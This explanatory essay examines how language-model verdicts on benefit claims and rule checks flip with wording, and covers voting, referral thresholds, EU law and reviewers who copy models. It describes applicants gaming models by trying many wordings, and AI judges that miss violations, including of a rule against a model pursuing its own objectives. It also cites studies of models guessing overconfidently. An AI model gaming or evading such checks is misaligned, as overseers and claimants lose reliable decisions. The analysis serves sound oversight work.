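If 50 officials decide benefit claims, a claimant's chances depend on which official reads the form. A single model would remove that variation, but it would apply the same boundary, including any mistakes in it, to every claimant.

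In 2022, Creel and Hellman argued that this kind of uniformity can be a wrong in itself. They think one employer with an arbitrary rule, such as interviewing only people with purple shoelaces, generally doesn't wrong the people it rejects, who can apply elsewhere. But if most employers use the same system to screen applicants, its arbitrary rules can shut the same people out of a whole field of work. Excluding someone that widely needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule doesn't provide. The harm can occur even if the system treats races and sexes equally by the usual measures.

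Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that a shared algorithm doesn't reduce the number of jobs. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people remain unemployed whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Different algorithms don't protect a strong candidate either. If every algorithm ranks someone second, but each ranks a different person first, that candidate may get no job. They add that bias may be easier to find in one algorithm than in the combined effects of many.

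This reply depends on the number of places being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a set threshold, more people would find work when the firms used different algorithms. They dismiss this point for hiring because it assumes extra jobs. But a benefits office may have to grant every valid claim, so their main objection doesn't apply there.

If officials wrongly refuse 10% of eligible claimants and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of eligible claimants would be refused by two officials in a row. A model with the same error rate that always gives the same answer to the same form would refuse the same 10% again. Repeat applications also help people who aren't eligible. If each official wrongly grants 10% of invalid claims, someone who applies to five of them has a 41% chance of success. Real officials share training and guidance, so their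 mistakes are probably not fully independent, and applying to another official would then help less than in these calculations.

Creel has suggested adding randomness to individual firms' decisions so that the same people don't lose every time. Hedden and Raghavan instead consider combining several algorithms into one, which could use more information than any of them alone, though they doubt this is always practical. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) gives immigration as an example of a decision that leaves little choice, because a country may deliberately have a single decision-maker. It also notes that separate models can share the same arbitrary patterns if they learned from the same data.

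People also have more reason to game a boundary that many decisions share. As Priest's rewritten complaints showed, someone with access to a model can try dozens of wordings in minutes and keep the one that works, which nobody can do with a human judge. Other applicants can then copy that wording. Hedden and Raghavan describe a theoretical model in which tricks help most when everyone faces a single test, because a trick improves the score on one test while real merit improves the score on all of them. But even with many tests, an applicant might do best by learning to trick one.

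The same access makes a model much easier to check. Suttle and Lillis could repeat their trials with only the order of the parties reversed, which nobody could do with a judge who remembers the first hearing. If a tester finds that order matters, the office can correct the model for every future claimant at once, whereas it would have to retrain officials one by one. But a correction can also introduce a new mistake for every claimant, and the office may not control when its model changes. Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available by the time Suttle and Lillis tested argument order, so they had to repeat the original trials on its successor.

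## How a flip should change trust in a verdict

When a model refuses a housing claim and then grants it after a change to the polite closing sentence, its answer on that claim deserves less trust than its overall record suggests, though the flip doesn't show which verdict was wrong. How much less trust it deserves depends on how easy the flip was to find.

Suppose the model is stable on 85% of an office's cases, giving its usual answer in 99% of runs, and unstable on the other 15%, giving its usual answer in only 60% of runs. Two runs then disagree about 2% of the time on a stable case and 48% of the time on an unstable one. If the office runs a case twice and the verdicts differ, the probability that the case is unstable rises from 15% to 81%. If they match, it falls only to about 9%. A single flip is therefore much stronger evidence that a case is unstable than a single match is that it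 is stable.

A flip is weaker evidence of instability if it took many runs to find. Over 36 runs, even a stable case has a 30% chance of producing at least one odd verdict. A disagreement somewhere among 36 runs raises the probability of instability only to 37%. Anyone who reports a flip should therefore also say how many runs it took to find.

### Finding the cause

When new wording flips a model's verdict, the model may have been close to a tie, so that either wording could have produced either verdict. It may also have responded to something irrelevant, such as politeness. Or the new wording may have changed the facts, in which case the new verdict could be right. A tester can usually tell which of these happened by running both versions several times and having people check whether they state the same facts.

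| Verdicts over repeated runs | Same facts in both versions? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions get a mixture of grants and refusals | Yes | A near-tie, in which the wording may have made no difference |
| One version nearly always gets a grant and the other a refusal | Yes | Sensitivity to something irrelevant |
| One version nearly always gets a grant and the other a refusal | No | A change in the facts, which may justify the new verdict |

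A few runs of each wording are often enough to tell an effect of wording from chance. If both wordings had an even chance of each verdict, five runs of each would split perfectly by wording only about once in 500 tries.

This check is weaker at temperature zero, because a model that is almost tied may still answer each wording the same way every time, so the tester needs more wordings. If a dozen harmless edits of different kinds produce mixed verdicts, the case is close to the boundary. If only the polite versions get a grant, politeness is probably the cause. To learn whether the model favours politeness in general, the tester has to make the same edit to many other cases and count the flips in each direction.

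Comparing the facts takes judgement. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that even a rewrite meant to preserve the content can change how deliberate an act seems or how close two people are, and both can affect blame. Whoever compares the versions shouldn't know the verdicts, because knowing that a flip happened will tempt them to find a difference that explains it.

### Trusting cases rather than models

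A model that is right on 93% of all cases may be right on 98% of the easy ones and only 65% of the rest. The 93% tells a claimant little, because the model's accuracy on a claim depends on which group the claim belongs to. Flip rates also vary between groups. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's moral dilemmas, verdicts that nobody was to blame flipped several times as often as verdicts that blamed the other person.

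But a biased model can be perfectly stable, so stability and truth are related in only one direction. Suppose the model grants a clear case with probability $p$, over all acceptable wordings and runs. Its error rate on that case is $p$ if the right answer is a refusal and $1-p$ if it is a grant, so it is at least

$$\min(p,\, 1-p).$$

If a clear case splits 60–40 across repeated runs, at least 40% of the verdicts are wrong. When every run gives the same verdict, they are either all right or all wrong, and more repeats won't show which.

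Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common stable mistakes are. They asked models trivia and science questions once at temperature zero and 15 more times with some randomness. If all 16 answers had the same meaning and were wrong, they called the mistake a self-consistent error. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. So as models improve, repeating a question may fail to reveal a growing share of their remaining mistakes.

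Tan and colleagues also tested ways of detecting errors. They scored each method by how often it rated a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, a method based on how much the answers vary scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The low score on self-consistent errors follows almost by definition, since they had selected those errors for not varying. But asking the model whether its own answer was true also worked less well on self-consistent errors, scoring 0.63 compared with 0.76 on inconsistent ones.

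Consistency is also a poor reason to choose one model over another. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models write something with a stated property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then judge whether it had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more mistakes that doctors had confirmed in clinical cases. The study had only ten models, and because it compared them with each other, it doesn't show that a given model's consistent answers are worse than its inconsistent ones.

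Within one system, however, stability is evidence that a verdict is correct. In the census data that Cooper, Lee and colleagues studied, predictions were wrong far less often for people about whom differently trained models mostly agreed. The strength of this evidence varies, so an office has to measure it, which it can do by finding the stable verdicts among past cases with known right answers and counting the errors. If 2% are wrong, a stable verdict on a similar case deserves about 98% trust, but it would deserve much less if 20% were wrong.

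### A test for a single case

An office can test the stability of one verdict in four steps.

1. List the facts that matter under the rule, and write ten or more versions of the case that keep all of them. Vary the vocabulary, sentence structure, order of the facts and order of the answer options. Add one version that changes a decisive fact, to make sure that the model can still change its mind.
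2. Ask two people who don't know the verdicts to check each version against the list, and drop any version that either of them rejects.
3. Run the original and every remaining version several times.
4. Report how the verdicts split, both between versions and between repeats of the same version, with the uncertainty.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's audit is a good example of how to do the second step. Two reviewers answered five yes-or-no questions about each rewrite, including whether only the intended feature had changed and whether the text read naturally. Of 100 rewrites, 94 passed every check. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used repeated runs to predict flips. They measured how much a model's verdicts varied in runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1, so that one odd run couldn't inflate both numbers.

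The uncertainty in the share of grants depends mainly on the number of versions. Suppose an office runs ten versions five times each, and eight versions always get a grant while two always get a refusal. If the 50 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of grants would be 67% to 89%. But the repeats added almost nothing, because each version always got the same verdict. Counting each version as one result gives an interval of 49% to 94%, so the model could be evenly split over all acceptable wordings. The office would need more versions, rather than more repeats, to narrow this range.

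Even a unanimous result leaves some doubt. If 20 versions all get the same verdict, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than 14% of similar versions would get the other one. Bringing that figure below 5% takes about 60 versions, all with the same verdict. These calculations assume that the versions are a random sample of what claimants might write. If one person or one language model wrote them all, they probably share a style, and copying the phrasing of real past applications would be better.

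The test provides little evidence about whether a verdict would survive a deliberate search for a wording that flips it. Someone who tries hundreds of wordings may find a rare one that does. For images, a certified radius guarantees that no change within a set distance alters the classification, but no similar guarantee covers every wording with the same meaning.

### What a vote can settle

If single runs are unreliable, the office could take the majority of 15. Suppose the model gives its usual answer to a case with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent. The majority then matches the usual answer with probability

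$$\sum_{k=8}^{15} \binom{15}{k} p^k (1-p)^{15-k}.$$

| Chance of the usual answer in one run | Chance that a majority of 15 gives it |
|---|---|
| 55% | 65% |
| 70% | 95% |
| 90% | 99.997% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs works best on cases that were already fairly stable. If a model gives its usual answer in 55% of runs, it takes about 270 runs for the majority to match that answer 95% of the time. The usual answer may also be wrong. If the model is right in only 45% of runs, a majority vote over 15 runs is right just 35% of the time.

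The office should keep a record of the split as well as the winner. If each vote is independently right with probability $p$ and the winning side leads by $d$ votes, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that the majority is right as

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^d}.$$

When 14 voters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote splits 8–6. With 15 voters, an 8–7 majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single voter.

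Taking a majority vote over many runs can make a model's verdict stable, but it doesn't make the case less contestable. Suppose informed officials split 55 to 45 on a claim, and the model's runs split the same way. A vote of 1,001 runs would almost always give the same verdict, but the officials would still be just as divided.

Voting can even increase the effect of wording. Suppose the polite version of a form gets a grant in 55% of runs and the blunt version in 45%, a gap of 10 percentage points. A majority vote over 15 runs widens the gap to 31 points, and a vote over 1,001 runs widens it to almost 100. Lowering the temperature has the same effect. It is therefore better to spread the votes over several checked wordings than to repeat one.

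### When voters make the same mistakes

All of this assumes that runs are independent, but runs of one model share its misconceptions. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B predict how thousands of American survey respondents had voted. The models were right about roughly 85% of individuals, but their predicted vote shares for some demographic groups were off by 10 percentage points or more. Taking the majority answer from repeated queries did not reduce these errors.

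Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the most common one among 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was $\bar\phi = 0.391$, which makes nine votes worth about as much as

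$$\frac{9}{1 + 8\bar\phi} = 2.2$$

independent ones. By this formula, no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single model on 71.8%, whereas Kohli estimated that independent voters with the same accuracy would have reached about 94%. Agreement still carried some information, since unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. Independent voters would have been right on more than 99.9% of those.

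*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with 15 models and 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, which was better than the average model (about 75%) but worse than the best one (90.5%). When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Tan and colleagues seem to disagree. They found that self-consistent errors rarely overlap between models: Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. But they counted an overlap only if the second model was also wrong in the same way every time, and their questions had no list of options to steer models toward one wrong answer. A second model can therefore catch some self-consistent errors, even if its vote is worth much less than an independent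 one.

*Odds Law* (2026) shows how shared errors limit the accuracy of a majority vote. Let $p(S)$ be the chance that a voter is right about a case, given the influences $S that all the voters share. As the number of voters grows, the share of cases the majority gets wrong approaches the probability that $p(S) < \tfrac12$. If a misleading phrase fools most models on 5% of cases, adding more models will never bring the error rate below 5%. If shared influences make voters less reliable but don't push them below 50%, the majority still converges on the right answer, but more slowly.

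Taking a majority vote can help when classifiers make different mistakes. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers built on the same model received different examples and context, and 24–30% of each one's errors were made by neither of the others. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of the three alone.

A simple majority may also be the wrong threshold. An office that considers wrongful refusals worse than wrongful grants could require 12 of 15 votes to refuse. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the votes of 28 language models to choose such thresholds based on how serious each kind of mistake is and how correlated the voters' errors are.

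### Chow's rule

A vote always produces a verdict, even when the case should go to a person. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when an automatic classifier should decline to decide. Suppose a wrong verdict costs $C_e$, a referral costs $C_r$, and the model's verdict has a probability $e$ of being wrong. Deciding automatically costs $eC_e$ on average, so the office should refer the case when

$$e > \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

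If a review costs £40 ($C_r$) and a wrong verdict costs £400 ($C_e$), the office should refer every case with more than a 10% chance of error. This assumes that reviewers are never wrong. If they get a share $h$ of referred cases wrong, the threshold rises to $C_r/C_e + h$.

You can apply the rule without knowing the exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example where a referral is treated as 0.2 times as bad as an error. In that case, a model should answer yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96, and refer the case if the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8.

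The two kinds of mistake can also have different costs. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs £1,000, because a family may lose its home, a wrongful grant costs £400, and a review by a person costs £40. The office should then refuse automatically only when the chance that the claim is valid is below 4%, grant automatically only when it is above 90%, and send all other claims for review.

*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow's rule fails if the probabilities are badly wrong. A model that reports 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time would keep cases it should refer. An office can avoid relying on reported confidence by grouping past cases by their results on the stability test and measuring the error rate in each group.

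A model's verdicts can be stable on a new type of tenancy and still be wrong, so the office needs a separate check for unfamiliar cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between referring a case because it is ambiguous and referring it because it is unlike anything in the training data.

### A docket of 1,000 cases

Suppose an office has 1,000 clear cases. The model is stable on 850 of them and wrong on 2% of those, for an expected 17 errors. It is unstable on the other 150 and wrong on 35%, for an expected 52.5 errors. If a human review costs 10% as much as an error, Chow's rule sends all the unstable cases to a person and none of the stable ones.

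| Policy | Cases for review | Expected errors among automatic verdicts | Error rate of automatic verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No referral | 0 | 69.5 | 7.0% |
| Refer 150 cases at random | 150 | 59.1 | 7.0% |
| Refer the 150 unstable cases | 150 | 17 | 2.0% |

*GLiDE* (2026) calls the share of cases decided automatically "coverage" and the error rate among them "selective risk". The last policy has a coverage of 85% and a selective risk of 2%. If each review takes half an hour, this policy requires 75 hours of review, compared with 500 for reviewing every case.

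Reviewers make mistakes too. If they get 10% of the referred cases wrong, the total falls from 69.5 errors to 32, and at the costs above, the office's expected cost falls from £27,800 to £18,800. If they get 25% wrong, there are still fewer errors than without review, but the reviews cost as much as they save.

A real stability test would also misclassify some cases. If it caught 80% of the unstable cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the stable ones, the office would refer about 163 cases, and 3.2% of the remaining verdicts would be wrong. Even a perfect test would leave the 17 errors among the stable cases, because nothing about those cases looks unusual.

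How well a vote of 15 runs could replace the referrals depends on how the errors are spread across the unstable cases. If the model has an independent 65% chance of being right on every run of every unstable case, voting would cut the 52.5 errors to about 17. But the same average could come from 100 cases on which the model is right 80% of the time and 50 on which it is right 35% of the time. Voting would then get nearly all of the 100 right but more of the 50 wrong, leaving about 45 errors. The office can't tell from the average error rate alone which situation it is in.

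If some of the 150 cases are contestable, "error" is the wrong term for them. One alternative measure is the share of informed people who would reject the verdict. If 40% would reject it whichever verdict the model gives, the case is far above the 10% threshold.

### Leaving the choice to the model

It would be simpler if the model declined uncertain cases itself. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that confident falsehoods are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. But *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests scored only on accuracy reward guessing, since a guess may earn a point and "don't know" never does.

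Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models do not yet reliably decline to answer when they should. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger models were little better at this than smaller ones. Questions without an agreed answer, which most resemble contestable cases, remained difficult.

Telling a model what a mistake costs has had little effect. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. Answering pays off only if the chance of being right is at least

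$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

or 90% for a penalty of nine points. They raised the penalty as high as 100, but the models kept answering almost everything. When Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence themselves, the scores of all ten models improved on a set of very hard questions. All ten still scored below zero, which is what a model would get for never answering, because their stated confidence was too high.

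*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Gemma 27B, an open Google model, declined more often when its confidence was low, and switched from mostly answering to mostly declining at about 39% confidence. Models may therefore use their confidence without applying the threshold an office wants.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows that frequent abstention is easy to mistake for good judgement. Moon told small open models to answer factual questions only if they were at least 75% likely to be right, and they abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the required probability from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding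 to the option to abstain and hardly at all to the threshold. Larger models may do better. According to Moon, four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would have scored higher by always abstaining.

Moon also corrected the models' confidence using questions with known answers, then applied the threshold outside the models. The models then answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as they should, with 46% answered at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when Moon applied a correction from one set of questions to another set, the models answered too many at 75% and did worse than if they had answered none. A benefits office should therefore set its referral threshold outside the model, using its own past cases, and recheck it whenever the model or the mix of claims changes.

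## Oversight and appeal when models decide

Even an office that refers its unstable cases to people will issue some wrong verdicts, so claimants need a way to challenge them. European law gives them a way to challenge many serious decisions, but it does not limit how often a verdict may flip.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and have a human step in. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

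In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide what counts as a decision. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed her score but withheld the details of its calculation as a trade secret, and argued that only lenders made decisions. The German court that referred the case pointed out that this could leave OQ without an explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the lender, which hadn't calculated it, would be unable to.

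According to the law firm Michalsons, the Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The ruling concerned credit scores, but the same reasoning may well cover a benefits model whose recommendations officials nearly always accept. If so, an office can't avoid Article 22 just by having an official approve each recommendation.

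The European Commission has proposed loosening this rule. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early draft by the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing Article 22 remained in force.

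The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that assess credit or eligibility for public benefits. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system, override it and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and as much resilience as possible to errors and inconsistencies. Article 86 lets people who believe a serious decision has harmed them ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

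Most of this isn't in force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 14 and 15 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Systems in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A housing office that installs a model in mid-2027 could therefore have three years before these duties apply.

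The regulation didn't postpone Article 86, which formally applied from 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so claimants may not be able to rely on it before then.

It is also unclear how much robustness Article 15 will demand. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin's *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* contrasts the Act's requirement that systems resist deliberate manipulation with evidence that such resistance is hard to achieve. The survey adds that instability undermines explanations, because there is no plausible explanation for a network's answer of "scorpion" when an invisible change to a photograph of a peacock produced it.

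American law on lending relies mainly on explanations. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that rejects an application must give the main specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't specific enough. But the Act gives no general right to have a person reconsider the application, and a specific reason may not reveal that a small change would have flipped the decision. In Arcuschin and colleagues' loan example, an applicant who learned only that the holiday counted against them would have no reason to suspect that wording might have mattered.

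### Reviewers who copy the model

A right to human review is worth little if the reviewer copies the model. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 by having 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

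Referral can waste money if reviewers copy the model's verdicts. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the office sent 150 unstable ones to reviewers who made mistakes on 10%, which cut the expected errors from 69.5 to 32. If those reviewers instead accept the model's verdict on 80% of the claims they receive, they let through 42 of the model's 52.5 errors among the 150 and make 3 of their own on the rest, so the total falls only to 62. At £40 per review and £400 per error, the office's expected cost is then £30,800, compared with £27,800 for no review. Review saves money in this example only if reviewers copy the model less than 60% of the time.

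The simplest precaution is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's verdict. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong suggestions when the software made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the model's. People rated the most effective designs lowest, so an office may have to require this step.

Reviewers could also see how often the model's verdict flipped. The closest evidence comes from Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, who found in 2020 that showing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but didn't make their decisions more accurate. Showing a flip rate might not improve accuracy either. A reviewer who learns that 18 of 20 versions led to a refusal may simply refuse.

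Showing the reviewer two versions of the claim that received opposite verdicts seems more promising, because the reviewer has no single verdict to copy. Comparing the versions would also reveal which considerations the model weighed differently. Nobody seems to have tested this on benefit claims, but an office could test it on past claims whose right answers it knows. The office would randomly show reviewers the model's verdict, the flip rate, both versions or none of these, and compare their mistakes.

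### What an appeal needs on record

To find out whether an irrelevant detail decided a claim, an appeal body has to be able to reconstruct the decision.

| Record | Why the appeal needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact input, including instructions and text added by software | Hidden text can change the verdict, as the date in one Llama template did |
| Model version, settings and number of runs | A newer model or another setting may give a different answer |
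| Score and threshold | They show how close the case was and where the office drew the line |
| Every tested variant, the checks on its facts and its verdict | They show whether wording mattered and how hard the flip was to find |
| What the reviewer saw, and when | It shows whether the reviewer decided independently |

The office should run the variants when it makes the decision, because it may not be able to do so later. The company may withdraw the model, as happened with Gemini 3 Pro during Suttle and Lillis's research. Automatic logs may also be missing or incomplete by then. The AI Act requires organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months (reproduced with proposed changes marked by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026), but an appeal can take longer than that. The general logging duty also doesn't clearly require organisations to keep the full text of each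 application.

Testing variants also avoids much of the problem with trade secrets. SCHUFA refused to disclose how it weighted each factor, but an appeal body can find out without the weights whether a model rejects a claim worded bluntly and grants the same claim worded politely. It needs only permission to submit both versions to the same model.

If the test finds a flip, the appeal body should order a fresh decision instead of automatically reversing the old one, which may still have been right.

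### Ten tries at a 10% chance

Claimants can also challenge a refusal informally, by applying again. If each try has an independent chance $p$ of approval, the chance of at least one approval in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.1$, the chance rises from 10% on one try to 65% over ten.

How much reapplying helps depends on whether the verdicts are independent. A model that always gives the same verdict on the same form would refuse all ten identical applications if it refused the first. A 10% approval rate can also be an average over claims with different chances. If half of the claims have no chance and the other half have a 20% chance on each try, only about 45% of all claims would succeed within ten tries. The overall approval rate therefore can't show how much reapplying helps, so an office needs to run individual claims through the model several times to find out.

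Retries help eligible claimants too, but mostly at first. Suppose 800 of 1,000 claimants are eligible, the model grants a valid claim 90% of the time and an invalid one 10% of the time, and everyone refused applies again. The second try corrects 72 wrongful refusals and adds 18 wrongful grants. The third corrects only about 7 wrongful refusals and adds 16 wrongful grants. In practice, some eligible people give up after one refusal, so unlimited retries also favour those with the most time and confidence.

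An office can deal with this in several ways, each of which puts the cost on different people.

| Remedy | What it achieves | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed verdict for the same facts | Nobody wins by trying again | Claimants whom the model wrongly refused |
| A limit on retries | Fewer lucky grants | Claimants who made a mistake on the form or whose circumstances changed |
| Several checked versions before the first verdict | Less luck in that verdict | The office, which pays for the extra runs |
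| A fresh review by a person | A chance to correct even stable mistakes | The office, which pays for the review, and the claimant, who waits |

A sensible combination is to keep the first verdict, allow one fresh review on request, and reopen the claim whenever the claimant supplies a new relevant fact. The verdict has to be tied to the facts of the claim rather than its exact text, or changing a comma would create a new case. But if the office misreads someone's income, keeping the verdict would preserve the mistake, so claimants should be able to see and correct the facts the office extracted.

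### A rule alone and among 56 others

AI companies also use models to judge whether other models follow rules. Weng and colleagues found that rewording a safety policy could reverse such a judge's verdict. A Princeton study published in November 2026 found that verdicts also depend on how many other rules the judge sees.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, had six models judge 500 conversations between people and AI systems against 57 rules. The rules were short statements based on OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. Each judge checked every conversation against all the rules in one request, and against each rule in a separate request. It could answer yes, no or unsure, and the researchers repeated every request five times.

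In one conversation, a parent asked whether a 10-year-old could safely take melatonin for sleep. The AI system called melatonin generally safe, suggested a dose and said it would probably try this for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice, such as medical advice, when it saw only that rule. When it saw all 57 rules, it found no violation and treated the lack of a safety warning as a minor concern.

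Liao and colleagues describe another case on their project page, in which an AI system urged someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B found a violation when it had only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, but described the same advice as encouraging safe behaviour when it had all the rules.

Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the two settings, and the rate was almost always lower when the judge saw the full set. Many of the largest shifts involved rules about style, such as being concise, but all six judges also became more lenient about a safety rule that forbids a model from pursuing its own objectives.

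To compare whole sets of rules, Liao and colleagues counted yes as 1, unsure as ½ and no as 0. If $Y_C$ is the verdict on the full set $C$ and $Y_i$ is the separate verdict on rule $i$, the judge is inconsistent when

$$Y_C \ne \max_i Y_i.$$

A conversation that breaks any one rule should count as breaking the set. Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the set had two rules, and on 40% to 80% when it had all 57. They were reading the individual rules differently, not simply combining verdicts badly. When they had to write down a verdict on every rule in the same response as the overall verdict, the overall verdict almost always matched the individual ones.

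Some of the growth with the number of rules could come from false alarms, though. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of separate checks, 57 independent checks will produce at least one false alarm on 44% of harmless conversations. Comparing each rule's violation rate between the two settings avoids this problem, so it gives better evidence that judges become more lenient.

A more lenient verdict may still be correct. The researchers had no correct verdicts to compare with, and they point out that courts often read a law as a whole. A judge given both "be thorough" and "be concise" may rightly excuse a short answer. The concern is that the judge decides which rules to relax, even when the people who wrote them meant some to be absolute.

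Liao and colleagues tried four ways to make the judges more consistent:

| Change | Effect on inconsistency |
|---|---|
| Requiring a written verdict on every rule | Fell in three judges and rose in two |
| Ranking the rules by authority | Fell in three judges, rose in two and didn't clearly change in one |
| Training one judge, Gemma-4-31B | Fell from 70.9% to 37.5% of new conversations |
| Rewriting the rules, with the same judge | Two rewritten sets resolved it on 17.8% and 21.4% of new conversations, and introduced it on 4.0% |

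The training rewarded Gemma when its verdict on the full set of rules matched the verdicts it had originally given on separate rules. Training changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the full set but only 3.7% of those on individual rules, so the model didn't become consistent by being lenient everywhere. It may still have learned to repeat its own false alarms. Liao and colleagues note that developers could equally train the separate verdicts to match the overall one, and argue that they should choose between the two deliberately.

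The researchers had Gemma-4-31B find conversations on which the rules were ambiguous and revise the rules to settle those cases. The two best rewritten sets both stated which rules take priority and added exemptions. A person still has to check the result, because an exemption can remove an inconsistency by permitting something the original rule was meant to forbid.

Until judges improve, the safest approach is probably to check each essential rule separately, together with its exceptions, and combine the answers with ordinary software. This takes many more requests and produces more false alarms, so people would have to review the violations it reports. They should also review a sample of the cases the judge passes, because a claimant can appeal against a refusal but nobody appeals when the judge misses a violation. The sample should be larger for advice in regulated fields, because *LLM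 Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found judges unreliable at spotting safety problems in advice on subjects such as finance, and more reliable with overt harms such as violence.

### Whether to bar models from some decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR already bars some fully automated decisions, and the AI Act's preamble states that humans should make final decisions in court. The argument for going further is strongest when a case is contestable and the consequences are serious, as in an eviction or an asylum claim. If informed people reasonably disagree, no accuracy test can show that the model was right. The claimant can still expect a decision from someone who has heard them and can be held responsible. A right to appeal against a model may not be enough, because proving that wording affected the decision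 takes time and expertise, and the reviewer may copy the model's verdict.

Defenders of automation can reply that people may be less consistent than models. The outcome of an asylum claim already depends heavily on which judge hears it, and a judge's stated reasons may leave out what influenced the decision. Making each judge more consistent is not enough. *Inconsistency on Multimember Courts* argues that this could make the decisions of a multi-judge court less consistent. A ban on automated decisions could therefore replace one kind of arbitrariness with a worse one, and claimants might wait longer for a decision.

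This reply is a good reason to measure how consistent human decisions are before banning models, but accountability matters too. A model could apply the same threshold to every asylum claim without anyone being answerable for where that threshold is set. If people can't agree on a right answer, having someone who must justify the decision may be worth some loss of consistency.

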